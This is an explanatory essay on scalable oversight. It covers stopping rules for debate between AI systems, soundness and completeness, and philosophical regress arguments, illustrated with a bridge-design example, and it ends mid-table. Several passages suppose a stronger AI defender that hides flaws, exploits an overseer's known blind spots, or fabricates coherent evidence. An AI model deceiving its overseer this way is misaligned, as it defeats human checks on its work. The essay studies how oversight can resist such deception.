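# Stopping rules for checking a stronger AI system's arguments

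## The problem of the overseer who cannot check everything

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Later papers keep returning to this definition. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a stricter version, which requires the method to stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

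The overseer, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, has to accept or reject a stronger system's claim without checking everything offered in support of it. One common proposal has another strong system look for flaws. The first system answers each objection, the second can object to the answer, and the overseer gives a verdict when the exchange ends. A stopping rule sets in advance when the exchange ends and which verdict follows. Work on these protocols has so far been mostly theoretical and experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

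### A bridge and a thousand steps

Suppose an AI system designs a road bridge and gives a 1,000-step argument that the design can bear its load. The argument has at most one wrong step, which would be enough to invalidate it. The overseer is a competent engineer with time to check perhaps ten steps. A second AI system, about as capable as the first, has read the whole argument and can raise objections. The first system is the defender, and the second is the challenger.

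The claim being checked is that all 1,000 steps are correct. The overseer has only the argument as evidence, although a bridge can stand even if the argument for it is flawed.

This invented case reflects a real worry. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Nobody can afford to have experts read every line of every contract that a model drafts in training, yet an error in a single line can be that expensive.

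Spot checks help little here. If one step is wrong and the engineer checks ten at random, the chance that the wrong step is among them is one in a hundred. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains which tasks allow spot checks. They work when a few wrong intermediate answers wouldn't change the final answer, for instance because several people answered each question and the majority answer was used. When the result depends on every answer, as it does in the bridge argument, the verifier has to check them all and saves no work.

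A challenger changes the arithmetic. It can name step 612, and then the engineer has one step to look at instead of a thousand.

### Why the replies need checking too

Say the challenger objects that step 612 uses the wrong strength for the steel in the hangers, the vertical rods that hold up the deck. The engineer checks the specification and finds a lower figure than the argument uses. The defender replies that a later amendment raised the steel grade. The challenger answers that the amendment covers only the main cables. The defender then cites a clause that extends the amendment to all members in tension, which include the hangers.

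An engineer who judged the design after each message would have rejected it, accepted it, rejected it and accepted it again, even if none of the messages contained a lie.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the choice of a holiday to show how a human's judgement can change during a debate. Bali looks better than Alaska until one side points out that the passport won't arrive in time, and looks better again once the other side mentions expedited service. The paper notes that flaws can have flaws of their own. It concludes that the debate should stop when the losing side sees nothing more it could say to change the human's mind and resigns, rather than when the human feels able to judge, because the human in the example felt able to judge at several points and was wrong at some of them.

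Both the defender's replies and the challenger's objections should stay open to attack, so that neither side automatically gets the last word. A reply is no more trustworthy than the original argument, because the same system produced both. If the overseer took objections on trust, a challenger could block every good proposal by inventing faults. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues turn this into a procedure in *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. A debater who faces an objection either concedes it or challenges it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the main claim of the next round, with its own arguments and objections.

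This procedure is not guaranteed to end. The bridge argument has only 1,000 steps, but the replies bring in new material (an amendment, a clause, a reading of the clause), so points to dispute can accumulate faster than the two sides work through them. *Writeup* therefore adds a depth limit, which is a maximum number of rounds.

The problem that "every judge needs a judge" is an old one in philosophy, and it arises wherever one AI model grades another. *Grading the Graders* (2026), the source of that phrase, lists places where a chain of checkers can properly stop: a mechanical procedure that decides the matter, a definition, or a convention such as the standard units behind measuring instruments. In the bridge dispute, a calculator settles the arithmetic in step 612, and the building code may define "tension member". But whether the assumed worst-case wind was reasonable is a matter of engineering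 judgement, which none of these stopping points will settle.

### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

Three proposals for scalable oversight recur in this literature.

Irving and colleagues introduced debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of the current model, and the model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which trains an agent on human feedback and then uses it to help people evaluate the next, more capable agent.

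Debate is the closest of these to the bridge case because it includes a challenger. The other two also base a verdict on a series of steps, and the overseer cannot check the higher ones without help. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes in one agent lead to larger ones in the next.

### Soundness and completeness

The study of interactive proofs in complexity theory offers a standard way to state what a good verdict procedure would achieve. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true.

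Soundness means that the overseer accepts a false claim with at most a small, stated probability, whatever the defender does. In the bridge example, a soundness error of 1% means that if one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, the engineer has at most a 1% chance of accepting the argument, however the defender hides the flaw or words its replies.

Completeness limits how often the overseer wrongly rejects a claim. It is the minimum probability that the overseer accepts a true claim that is honestly defended. With completeness of 95%, the overseer accepts a flawless bridge argument at least 95 times in 100.

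Accepting correct arguments and rejecting flawed ones are each trivial alone. An engineer who rejects every design never approves a flawed argument, but never approves a correct one either. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows that the two goals also conflict in practice for human checkers who make mistakes, because every extra check is another chance to catch a false claim and another chance to reject a true one by accident. Suppose the engineer always recognises the wrong step when checking it, but also rejects a correct step one time in fifty. Ten random checks then pass a flawless argument about 82% of the time and a flawed one about 81% of the time, so the engineer learns almost nothing about whether the argument is flawed.

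Soundness must hold whatever the defender does, which makes it a much stronger requirement than a good track record. An overseer who judges 99 in 100 bridge arguments correctly may still misjudge one kind every time, and a defender that knows this can supply that kind on purpose. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the chance of accepting each false claim separately, without averaging over tasks.

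For debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the verifier to accept true claims with some probability above one half and false claims with some probability below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The condition on false claims, called soundness, must hold against every possible defender, even one with unlimited computing power, but it assumes that the challenger follows its prescribed honest strategy. Chen and colleagues consider this dependence on the challenger a weakness because debate then needs two systems of equal ability, proper incentives to argue, and truthfulness on at least one side.

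### Five ways to end the exchange

The table applies five stopping rules to the bridge.

| Stopping rule | When the exchange ends | Verdict | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | The dispute comes down to a question that the overseer, or a trusted mechanical checker, can settle directly | Goes to the side that is right on that question | Everything now turns on one calculation in step 612, and the engineer does it |
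| No objection left (the silence rule) | No challenger has an objection left | Accept | The challenger has read all 1,000 steps and raises nothing further |
| Opinion unchanged | New arguments no longer move the overseer | Whatever the overseer now believes | The engineer was 90% confident several messages ago and still is |
| Enough checks passed | The evidence from passed checks reaches a threshold fixed in advance, or a check fails | Accept at the threshold, reject on a failure | Randomly chosen steps keep passing until the threshold is met |
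| Budget exhausted | Time, money or rounds run out | None, without a further convention | Twenty rounds are over and the hangers are still in dispute |

Irving and colleagues illustrate the base case with a debate over how many primes lie below a very large number. The challenger repeatedly picks the half of the range where it says the count is wrong, until one number remains for the judge to test.

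Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose the silence rule, under which people should trust a trained model's output as long as its opponent points out no flaw. One of their protocols also applies this rule during training. As Holland and colleagues describe it, the opponent can stop at any round and call in the verifier, and if the opponent never does, the claim wins.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal *AI safety via market making* has one model predict what a person will end up thinking while another looks for arguments that would change that prediction. The process repeats until the predictions stop changing. Zhang and colleagues use the fourth rule, keeping a running total of evidence that grows with each passed check.

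Designers can combine the rules and attach different verdicts to the same ending. In the procedure of Barnes and colleagues, when no disputed objection remains, the judge learns that the debaters conceded every objection and had no obvious new ones. The judge weighs this as evidence before deciding, so the claim does not win automatically.

The fifth rule differs from the others because running out of rounds has nothing to do with the bridge. The defender had the last word after twenty rounds only because the number of turns was even. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the verdict will be when the limit is reached. Zhang and colleagues have the overseer reject, and rounds spent on clarifying questions also count towards the limit. This protects soundness but reduces completeness, because a correct argument fails if the checker is slow. At the depth limit in *Writeup*, the judge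 compares the two sides of the last round and picks one. A more permissive convention would accept any claim that no objection has yet defeated.

Rejecting a claim by default is not always the cautious choice, either. Turning down a new design causes a delay, but rejecting a warning that a bridge in use is about to fail leaves traffic running over it.

### Ended, justified, true

A stopping rule makes it easy to confuse three separate questions: when the exchange ends, whether the claim is then justified, and whether it is true.

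The engineer can run out of rounds before resolving step 612. The exchange then ends without justifying the claim, although all 1,000 steps may be correct. The engineer can also be justified in accepting a false claim. This happens, for example, when the engineer follows a rule with a soundness error of 1%, every assumption behind the rule holds, and a flawed argument still gets through.

Even if a 1% bound holds, more than 1% of accepted arguments can be flawed. Suppose nine out of ten arguments that reach the engineer contain a wrong step, and the rule accepts 1% of those and 95% of the flawless ones. About 9% of the accepted arguments are then flawed. The bound limits how often the procedure accepts a flawed argument, but the share of accepted arguments that are flawed also depends on how many flawed ones the defender submits.

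Experimenters can test whether a convinced overseer is right because, unlike the engineer with the bridge, they have experts or known answers to check against. In the design that Bowman and colleagues recommend, people without expert knowledge work with a capable but untrustworthy model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts join only at the end, to judge whether it does. A simplified first trial used multiple-choice questions in place of the experts. Participants who consulted an AI assistant beat the assistant's own score by about 10 percentage points, though the method worked imperfectly.

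An early commenter on *AI safety via market making* raised the same worry about the rule of stopping when a person's opinion no longer changes, which can happen even if the person hasn't reached the correct answer.

Some advocates of debate never meant a single exchange to justify a claim. Beth Barnes, first author of *Writeup*, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that someone who ran only one debate would have no particular reason to believe the answer. She said debate was meant to provide a training signal, so that a model rewarded for winning over a long period ends up giving correct answers. Irving and colleagues likewise allow the trained system to answer without a debate. On this view, any justification comes from the training history, and the engineer who watches one exchange about one bridge expects more from it than Barnes would promise.

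## Regress, foundations and claims that stand until challenged

The problem that every judge needs a judge is one case of the regress of reasons. When a speaker backs a claim with a reason, a listener can ask why anyone should believe that reason, and can ask the same about every further answer. Aristotle discussed this regress, and in the second century AD the sceptic Sextus Empiricus used it to argue for suspending judgement. Philosophers still disagree about where, if anywhere, a chain of reasons may properly end.

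### Agrippa's trilemma

The version that Sextus passed on is now named after another sceptic, Agrippa. Suppose the defender asserts that the hangers are strong enough, and the challenger asks why. The defender can decline to give a reason, which leaves a bare assertion. It can fall back on something it has already said, which is circular. Or it can give a new reason, and the challenger asks why again. Nobody can produce new reasons for ever, so the defender eventually reaches a bare assertion or a circle.

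Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein, who wrote the entry on scepticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set this out as an argument. A basic belief, in their terms, is one that is justified, but not by other beliefs. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

1. Every justified belief is either basic or justified by other beliefs.
2. There are no basic beliefs.
3. Every chain of supporting beliefs therefore goes on for ever, runs in a circle, or contains an unjustified belief.
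4. An endless chain justifies nothing.
5. A circular chain justifies nothing.
6. A chain that contains an unjustified belief justifies nothing.
7. So there are no justified beliefs.

The first line only applies the definition. The third follows from the second, because the one structure it leaves out is a chain that ends in a basic belief. Each of the remaining four premises has opponents.

### Where a chain may end

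Foundationalists reject the second premise. They think basic beliefs exist, and many say that experience justifies them. Moderate foundationalists hold that seeing a tomato in good light justifies the belief that a tomato is there, while traditional foundationalists allow only the belief that one seems to see a tomato, which is harder to get wrong. Ernest Sosa's *The Raft and the Pyramid* adds that, under foundationalism, every branch of support must terminate. A reading on a testing machine might end the branch about the strength of the steel, but the branch about the worst-case wind would still need its own ending.

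In *Infinitism*, Klein asks why a chain of reasons should stop at a particular belief and not one step earlier or later. A foundationalist will point to some special feature of that belief, such as having come from perception. If the feature doesn't make the belief more likely to be true, stopping there is arbitrary. If it does, the foundationalist has given a further reason for the belief, and the chain has not stopped.

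William Alston answered that a belief can be justified even if the believer has no justified opinion about whether it is. Klein grants this for propositions, but says that a person who cannot answer the question once someone has raised it has less right to go on believing. Reliabilists disagree with Klein because they hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can tell. That would let the engineer stop at any question on which their judgement is in fact reliable. But a stopping rule has to specify those questions beforehand, and nobody can do that using reliability they cannot detect.

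Coherentists reject the picture of justification as a chain, so they don't look for a last reason. They hold that whole systems of beliefs are justified or not, and that support runs in both directions. For example, the wind records make the load estimate credible, and the load estimate fits what similar bridges have withstood. Checking comes closest to an end when one set of beliefs about the bridge fits together better than its rivals. In the standard objection, a swimmer and a person reading in an armchair swap their entire sets of beliefs. Both sets are as coherent as before, yet the swimmer now believes she is sitting in an armchair with a book. Some coherentists reply that an acceptable system must include beliefs about one's current experiences, but there is no agreement on whether this repairs the theory. The objection matters for oversight because a capable defender could make invented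 wind records fit everything else it had told the engineer.

Infinitists reject the premise that an endless chain of reasons justifies nothing. Klein (2006), in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, holds that the kind of knowledge people value most requires an endless series of non-repeating reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* explains that the believer need not recite the whole series, but must have the reasons available and give as many as the situation demands. The engineer may stop provisionally once the questions raised have been answered, but the last reason remains as open to challenge as the first.

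Critics object that inference only passes justification along, so an endless chain of reasons never acquires any. Klein replies that giving reasons adds justification. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, answers that a foundationalist can also raise the credibility of a questioned claim by giving reasons, without being dogmatic.

Another objection is that an endless chain of reasons can be built for any claim and for its opposite. A defender can support P with "Q, and if Q then P", support that with "R, and if R then (Q, and if Q then P)", and so on without end. Replacing P with "not P" throughout gives an equally long chain for the opposite conclusion. Infinitists have replied by restricting which reasons count as available, or by borrowing elements of foundationalism. Without such a restriction or addition, a defender's ability to answer a hundred questions in a row is no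 evidence that the hangers will hold, because a defender of the opposite claim could do it too.

Some philosophers, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, reject the remaining premise, that an unjustified belief spoils the chain. They think chains end in posits, which are neither justified nor unjustified. Wittgenstein noted that people long took it for granted that nobody had been to the moon. Engineers treat building codes in a similar way, and their disputes do end there. Sceptics reply that a society's habit of not questioning something does not make it acceptable. If anything, the moon example supports them, since people have now been there.

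### Being justified and justifying

The trilemma is about having a justified belief, but Sextus reaches it through a conversation. Alston thought that philosophers confuse having a justified belief with showing that it is justified. A person can be justified in believing something without showing it, and even without being able to. Robert Audi compares this to a small child, who can have a good character but be unable to defend it against attack.

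Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, quotes both and objects that their picture makes believers into spectators, who find out whether their beliefs are justified and then report it. Leite points out that people asked for their reasons usually consider what supports the belief and commit themselves to a reason on the spot, rather than investigating what caused the belief. Leite concludes that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend a belief adequately when the occasion calls for it.

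A regress in conversation need not imply a regress in justification. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, Rescorla (2009) holds that speakers must defend any assertion that someone challenges, so no assertion is foundational in conversation. He combines this with a foundationalist account of justified belief. On this view, an engineer's eyesight could justify the belief that a gauge reads 400, however long a challenger kept asking for reasons.

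Leite's later work shows the reverse combination, in which the conversation ends but the regress of support continues. Perrine's *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism* describes how Leite lets a conversation end at a "terminating claim", which the speaker need not defend unless someone offers a reason to doubt it. The belief behind the claim still needs support. Where no other support is at hand, Leite finds it in the belief that there is no reason to doubt the claim, then in the belief that there is no reason to doubt *that*, and so on. Perrine considers this regress vicious.

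Endless questions therefore lead to the sceptical conclusion only if we also assume that people who cannot keep defending a claim do not know it. Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, suggests that something like this assumption motivated the ancient sceptics. Rejecting it helps the defender more than the engineer. A strong system might be justified in believing that the bridge will stand because its methods are reliable, even if it cannot show this to anyone. The engineer does not share those methods and has to rely on what the system can show.

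Bronner disputes the assumption that only another assertion can answer a challenge. Someone who says a watch is broken can hold up the visibly broken watch. The listener can't then ask for a justification of the watch, because it is neither true nor false. Similarly, the engineer could pull a sample of the hanger steel until it snaps. But a challenger can still ask whether the sample is relevant, since it may come from a better batch than the rest. Bronner accepts that showing things does not end questions about relevance.

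Some questions about relevance need no answer. Plumer (2018), in *Informal Logic's Infinite Regress*, attributes one kind of regress to treating "these premises support this conclusion" as another premise, which then needs its own support. Plumer regards relevance as a standard we apply to an argument from outside it. On that account, the question about the batch should be answered, but requiring the argument to include proof of its own relevance can lead to endless further demands without giving the engineer any information about the steel.

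### Default and challenge

Robert Brandom and Michael Williams hold a view, often called default and challenge, that some claims stand until someone gives a ground for doubting them. A bare "why?" does not oblige the speaker to defend such a claim, so a conversation can end before the questions run out. If a challenger does give a ground for doubt, the speaker may question that ground in turn. For example, a speaker who says that the drawings are in millimetres does not have to answer "how do you know?" but does have to respond to "sheet 14 is in inches".

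In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009), Rescorla calls the supporters of this view dialectical foundationalists and defends the rival position, dialectical egalitarianism, on which every challenged assertion needs a defence. Rescorla accepts the consequences even in a silly case. A man told the pianist Edward Steuermann that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did, and the man called him a liar. Rescorla thinks that the burden then fell on Steuermann, at least for the moment. (Bronner's comment is that Steuermann could simply have played.)

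Klein and other critics call the default view dogmatic because it allows a speaker to insist on a premise that somebody disputes. Its supporters then have to say which claims have default status. Leite grants it to claims that the speaker correctly and responsibly believes there is no reason to doubt, meaning that no true proposition, known or unknown, counts against them. Perrine shows that this criterion covers too many claims. In Leite's own example, someone comes out of the study and says, "My sister is unhappy with her job." A spouse may reasonably ask why, even if the claim is true, well founded and free of any reason for doubt.

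Leite's test has a worse problem for an overseer. Applying it requires knowing whether any true proposition counts against step 612, which is what the engineer is trying to find out. If only the defender has seen the wind data, its claim about the wind may go unchallenged because nobody else has the information needed to doubt it.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, examined rules that assign the burden of proof by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it and by the consequences, and found that all of them fail. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) goes further and treats one-sided burdens as exceptions that belong in law courts and formal debates, which do not aim directly at truth. It holds that everyone must give reasons in other settings.

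*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes the burden of giving arguments in a discussion from the burden of having enough evidence for what one believes. A default can free the defender of a claim from the first burden, but it does not give an engineer evidence that a bridge is safe. A rule may therefore let that claim stand in the discussion without entitling anyone to drive over the bridge.

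Egalitarians face their own version of the worry about starting points, since on Rescorla's account a speaker may choose reasons because a particular audience already accepts them. *Foundations for nothing and facts for free?* (2011) examines the epistemic risk of doing so. A defender that knows which premises the engineer never questions can build its whole case on them.

### Annis and the choice of objectors

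*A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification* (Annis, 1978) defines justification partly in terms of the audience. In its example, Jones, who has no medical training, believes that a virus causes polio because he remembers a newspaper reporting that Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, said so. That is good enough in ordinary conversation, but in an examination for a medical degree Jones would have to say much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, Annis held that people are justified only if they can meet certain objections that express real doubts, and that it matters who raises them. The chain of reasons ends when the believer can satisfy the appropriate group of objectors.

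This idea is harder to apply when a group lacks the expertise to object. Suppose that town councillors with no training in engineering can think of nothing to ask about step 612. Annis can say that they were the wrong objectors, just as Jones's neighbours would be the wrong examiners. But somebody then has to choose the right ones, and must first judge who is competent. If the defender is stronger than every available reviewer, there may be no suitable objectors.

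Ten qualified engineers who all learned from the same textbook are harder to dismiss, because they hold the right posts and raise honest doubts. If the textbook has the wrong formula for hangers, the defender can answer all their questions and a flawed argument passes. This does not refute Annis, since justified beliefs can be false. But satisfying all ten is little better evidence than satisfying one, and a rule that only requires appropriate objectors does not account for this.

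In an intimidated group, somebody sees the flaw and keeps quiet. Annis's condition depends on whether the believer can meet objections, so an objection that nobody raises could still block justification if the believer couldn't answer it. But the engineer hears only what people say, and the minutes of the meeting would look the same if nobody had doubts.

### When silence means agreement

Sanford Goldberg argues that listeners are normally entitled to treat silence as acceptance. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, sets out the argument in order to reject it. Goldberg reasons that conversation is cooperative and that people who silently reject a claim risk misleading the others about what they themselves think, and perhaps about the facts. People therefore have reason to speak up when they disagree, and others may rely on them to do so. Goldberg allows two exceptions, when the exchange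 was never a cooperative conversation and when something else explains the silence better.

Lackey thinks the exceptions, in which people stay silent without agreeing, are the normal case. Some people save their objections for when they will count, as parents do with teenagers. Others lack the power to object safely, as prisoners do with guards. Temperament and culture keep some people quiet, and often people are just tired or thinking about something else. Even within one culture, silence has several conflicting meanings. Observers usually can't tell which explanation applies. Lackey adds that when Martin Luther King said a time comes "when silence is betrayal", he was urging people to speak, which would have been pointless if people always spoke up.

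In *The Duty to Object* (2018), Lackey argues that people have a duty to object to false or unwarranted claims, and that its strength varies. The duty grows when nobody else objects and weakens when someone does, as when one guest corrects another who gave the wrong closing time for a restaurant. It is also stronger for people with status, who risk less by objecting and have more effect. Lackey cites an experiment by Kevin Munger in which people who posted racist abuse on Twitter cut back significantly after a rebuke from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. Lackey compares the duty to charity, which nobody has to practise on every occasion. Even conscientious reviewers can therefore let a particular error pass without failing in their duty.

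Goldberg and Lackey disagree about whether silence shows agreement. An overseer also needs to know whether that agreement is evidence that the argument is sound. Both questions depend on how likely reviewers would be to stay silent if the argument had a flaw. The figures below are invented and assume ten reviewers and an argument with one flaw. In the uniform group, either everyone notices the flaw or nobody does. In the other groups, each reviewer notices or misses it independently.

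| Group | Chance that a reviewer notices the flaw | Chance of speaking up after noticing | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, independent and willing | 50% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Incompetent | 2% | 90% | 83% |
| Uniform | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Intimidated | 50% | 5% | 78% |

Suppose that half of all arguments are flawed and that flawless ones never draw an objection. If the first group stays silent, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 0.3%. If the intimidated group stays silent, it falls only to 44%. The engineer can't tell these cases apart from the silence alone, and needs separate evidence about the reviewers, such as how often they have reported flaws planted on purpose. An AI challenger's silence calls for the same kind of evidence, because its training can affect whether it objects, as rank and shyness do for human reviewers.

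## Which objections an arguer must answer

Reviewers may raise more objections than anyone has time to answer, and each answer gives them something new to object to. Informal logicians, who study arguments in ordinary language, have disagreed since the 1990s about how many objections an arguer must answer.

### The core and the dialectical tier

Logic textbooks usually define an argument as premises offered in support of a conclusion. The philosopher Ralph Johnson calls this the illative (inferential) core. He holds that a complete argument also needs a dialectical tier, in which the arguer answers objections and deals with alternative positions. In *Commentary on Govier*, Johnson (1997) compares an argument without this tier to a two-storey house missing its upper floor.

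*More on arguers and their dialectical obligations* (Johnson, 1999) holds that the main purpose of arguing is to persuade people rationally. People argue about disputed matters, so an audience will usually know of some objections and would be right to withhold agreement until the arguer answers them. Johnson adds a condition called manifest rationality, which requires arguers both to be rational and to look rational to their audience. Someone who ignores a well-known objection fails this condition, even with good private reasons for ignoring it.

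Suppose Ruth wants her brother Paul to take the train with her to a wedding on Saturday instead of driving. The core of her argument is that the ceremony is at one and the timetable shows a train that arrives at 11:40. Paul objects that engineering work has been closing the line at weekends. Ruth answers that the operator's website lists no work for Saturday, which adds a dialectical tier to her argument.

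### Govier's regress

Ruth's answer is a small argument of its own. Its premise is that the website lists no work, and its conclusion is that the trains will run. Trudy Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, welcomed Johnson's idea but saw that this makes trouble for it:

1. Every argument needs a dialectical tier.
2. The tier consists of replies, and each reply is an argument.
3. Each reply therefore needs a dialectical tier of its own.
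4. That tier consists of further replies, which need tiers as well, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can give endlessly many replies, so nobody can complete an argument.

This regress comes from a duty to answer objections, unlike the sceptic's regress of reasons. Paul can start it by objecting that the website listed no work last month either, yet he spent that Saturday on a replacement bus.

Govier considers three ways to judge an arguer's reply to an objection. If nobody judges it, any reply deals with the objection. If people judge only its core, meaning its premises and conclusion, the regress of objections and replies stops, but there can still be strong evidence against the conclusion even when the premises are good. If people also judge how the reply handles objections to it, the regress continues. Govier rejects the first option and finds the second not entirely satisfactory. In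 a footnote, she says that arguers realistically face an indefinitely long regress.

She begins her remedy by defining terms. She calls Ruth's premises and conclusion the main argument, which is complete on its own. Ruth's replies are supplementary arguments, and the main and supplementary arguments together make up Ruth's case. People can finish an argument in this sense, but they still need to know when they have made a case.

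Govier offers two standards. An arguer has an Exhaustive Case if the main argument is cogent (its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient) and the arguer has dealt with every objection and alternative raised so far. Dealing with an objection can mean rebutting it or changing the argument to allow for it. For a Good Case, the arguer has to deal with only the significant objections and alternatives. Both tasks are finite because they cover only what has been raised so far, but someone can raise a new objection later. Govier accepts this because she thinks few issues worth arguing about are ever settled for good.

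Her definitions also stop the regress in a way she doesn't mention. They require each reply to be cogent but not to have a dialectical tier, so each reply is judged only on its core, an option she had found unsatisfactory.

### Johnson's answers to the regress

In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, Johnson (2002) quotes a later passage in which Govier described the dialectical tier as "a staircase that mounts forever", and he gives three answers to it.

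Johnson says first that only the paradigm case of an argument needs a dialectical tier, and he apologises that his book was confusing on this point. If Ruth's reply is not a paradigm case, it needs no tier. But Johnson's colleague Hans Hansen asked what prevents the regress among arguments that do need a tier, and Johnson leaves that question open in a note.

Johnson also argues that the premises in the core face a similar problem, the regress of reasons, and that whatever ends that regress should end this one too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the dialectical tier is uniquely troublesome, but it depends on a solution that philosophers have not agreed on.

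Johnson's remaining answer is to define more carefully what belongs in the tier. The arguer must choose the appropriate objections, state each one accurately, and respond to it adequately. Johnson suggests judging whether a response is adequate by its core alone. This stops the regress but has the problem Govier identified, because Ruth's reply about the website could pass even though she has no answer to Paul's story about the bus.

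### Choosing among objections

Even one level of replies can take too much time. The philosopher John Searle once said that he would have time for nothing else if he answered everyone who objected to his views. Govier therefore limits the duty to significant objections. She counts an objection as significant if it would ruin the argument if correct, or if the audience takes it seriously, even when the arguer thinks it is silly. She considered relying on logical merit alone, but arguers would then have to judge objections to their own views, and they might be biased.

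Johnson doubts that audiences are better judges, because their members disagree with one another and may all be unaware of a good objection. Govier's Good Case covers only objections that somebody has raised, but Johnson holds that arguers must also deal with a serious objection that they alone know of. Suppose Ruth is urging Paul to take the train to a party, and only she knows that the last train home leaves before the party ends. By Johnson's standard, she must address that objection even if Paul never raises it.

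Johnson also narrows the list of objections an arguer must answer. One reply is enough for everyone who makes the same objection. In his 1999 paper, an objection is serious if it comes with an argument, appears to show that the original argument is wrong, and targets a crucial premise. *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations* (Johnson 2001) makes the duty to answer an objection proportional to its power to undermine the argument. Detailed criticism therefore takes priority over bare objections, and praise ranks near the bottom.

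The best-known version of Johnson's criteria is in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus* (2007), which compares objections to incoming fire. An objection needs an answer if, like a shell, it could do serious damage (strength) and comes from close enough to hit (proximity). The third criterion, salience, is how prominent the objection is in the discussion. Johnson had set salience aside in 1999 because a prominent objection can be weak. He admits that all three criteria are still metaphors.

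Govier's later proposal, which she calls pragmatic minimalism, is that arguers should find and answer one objection to their conclusion, one objection to their argument, and one alternative position. This avoids having to rank objections. Johnson asks why one and not two, and complains that the rule ignores how strong the objections are. The rule also ends the regress only if it applies to the main argument alone. If it applied to replies as well, the three replies would require nine more, and those nine would require 27.

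*Dialectical tier argumentation as structured by proposing and advising* (1999) argues that the duty to answer objections depends on what the speaker is doing, because proposing carries different burdens from advising.

Objections can be ranked by strength, proximity and salience, but Johnson sets no level below which the arguer may ignore one. Even with such a level, the regress of objections and replies would end only if few enough objections passed it. Suppose each argument or reply draws, on average, *m* objections that deserve an answer. The main argument then needs *m* replies, those need *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total number of replies is *m*/(1 − *m*), which is one when *m* is 0.5 and nine when it is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. Neither Johnson nor Govier gives a reason to think that *m* stays below 1, and a challenger trained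 to find objections would raise it.

### Aikin's defeaters

Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, derives the duty to answer objections from the hearer's justification. Suppose Paul believes, based on the timetable, that the train will arrive in time. A defeater is information that is true, or that Paul has good reason to believe, and that would make his belief unjustified if he added it to his evidence.

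Aikin distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Weekend engineering work is an undercutting defeater, because it makes the timetable a poor guide without showing that they will be late. A notice that every train on Saturday is cancelled would be a rebutting defeater, because it gives Paul reason to think the belief is false.

A reply is information that makes the belief justified again despite the defeater. If Ruth shows that the work has finished, the timetable counts as evidence again. If she shows instead that the replacement bus arrives by noon, she justifies the belief with new evidence.

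On this account, Ruth owes Paul an answer because, without one, he would not be justified in agreeing with her. Aikin extends the duty to unfounded objections, since a hearer who believes such an objection cannot rationally accept the conclusion until he sees why the objection fails. The definition of a defeater doesn't quite support this, because it leaves out objections that are both false and unjustified. Aikin needs a looser definition that includes whatever the hearer takes to be a defeater.

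His critics think the duty is excessive. Jonathan Adler says that arguers may dismiss an objection without explaining why if they have good reason to think it fails. Amy Ohler thinks it is irrational to answer criticism that one knows is misguided. Aikin replies with the case of an expert who has long known about an objection and has good reasons to set it aside. The expert sees no point in discussing it, but the refusal looks dogmatic to a less informed hearer. Even if the expert's argument is good, it may give that hearer no reason to accept it. An engineer checking a stronger system's arguments is in the hearer's position, so Aikin's reply is more convincing in the engineer's case.

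His account is less helpful when the hearer is easily satisfied. The definition of a reply doesn't require it to be true, so Ruth could fulfill her duty with a convincing falsehood. She must also answer objections that Paul would be likely to meet in similar discussions, but not objections that nobody would think of.

Aikin thinks the usual answers to the regress of reasons may also work for this regress. The foundationalist and coherentist answers would stop it. The infinitist answer would only shorten it. On that answer, every finite case is incomplete, and people stop because they get tired, bored or hungry, promising to resume if questions come up. Aikin doesn't choose among the three.

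### Where Ruth may stop

Paul has now objected to the train because of the engineering work and to the website because it was wrong last month. Ruth rings the station, and a clerk confirms that the trains will run. The table applies each account to the whole exchange.

| Account | What Ruth must deal with | Where she may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Govier's Good Case | Both of Paul's objections, since the bus story makes the website a poor premise | After the phone call, until someone raises another significant objection |
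| Govier's pragmatic minimalism, for the main argument only | One objection to taking the train, one to her reasons, and the option of driving | After one careful answer to each, even if Paul still distrusts the website |
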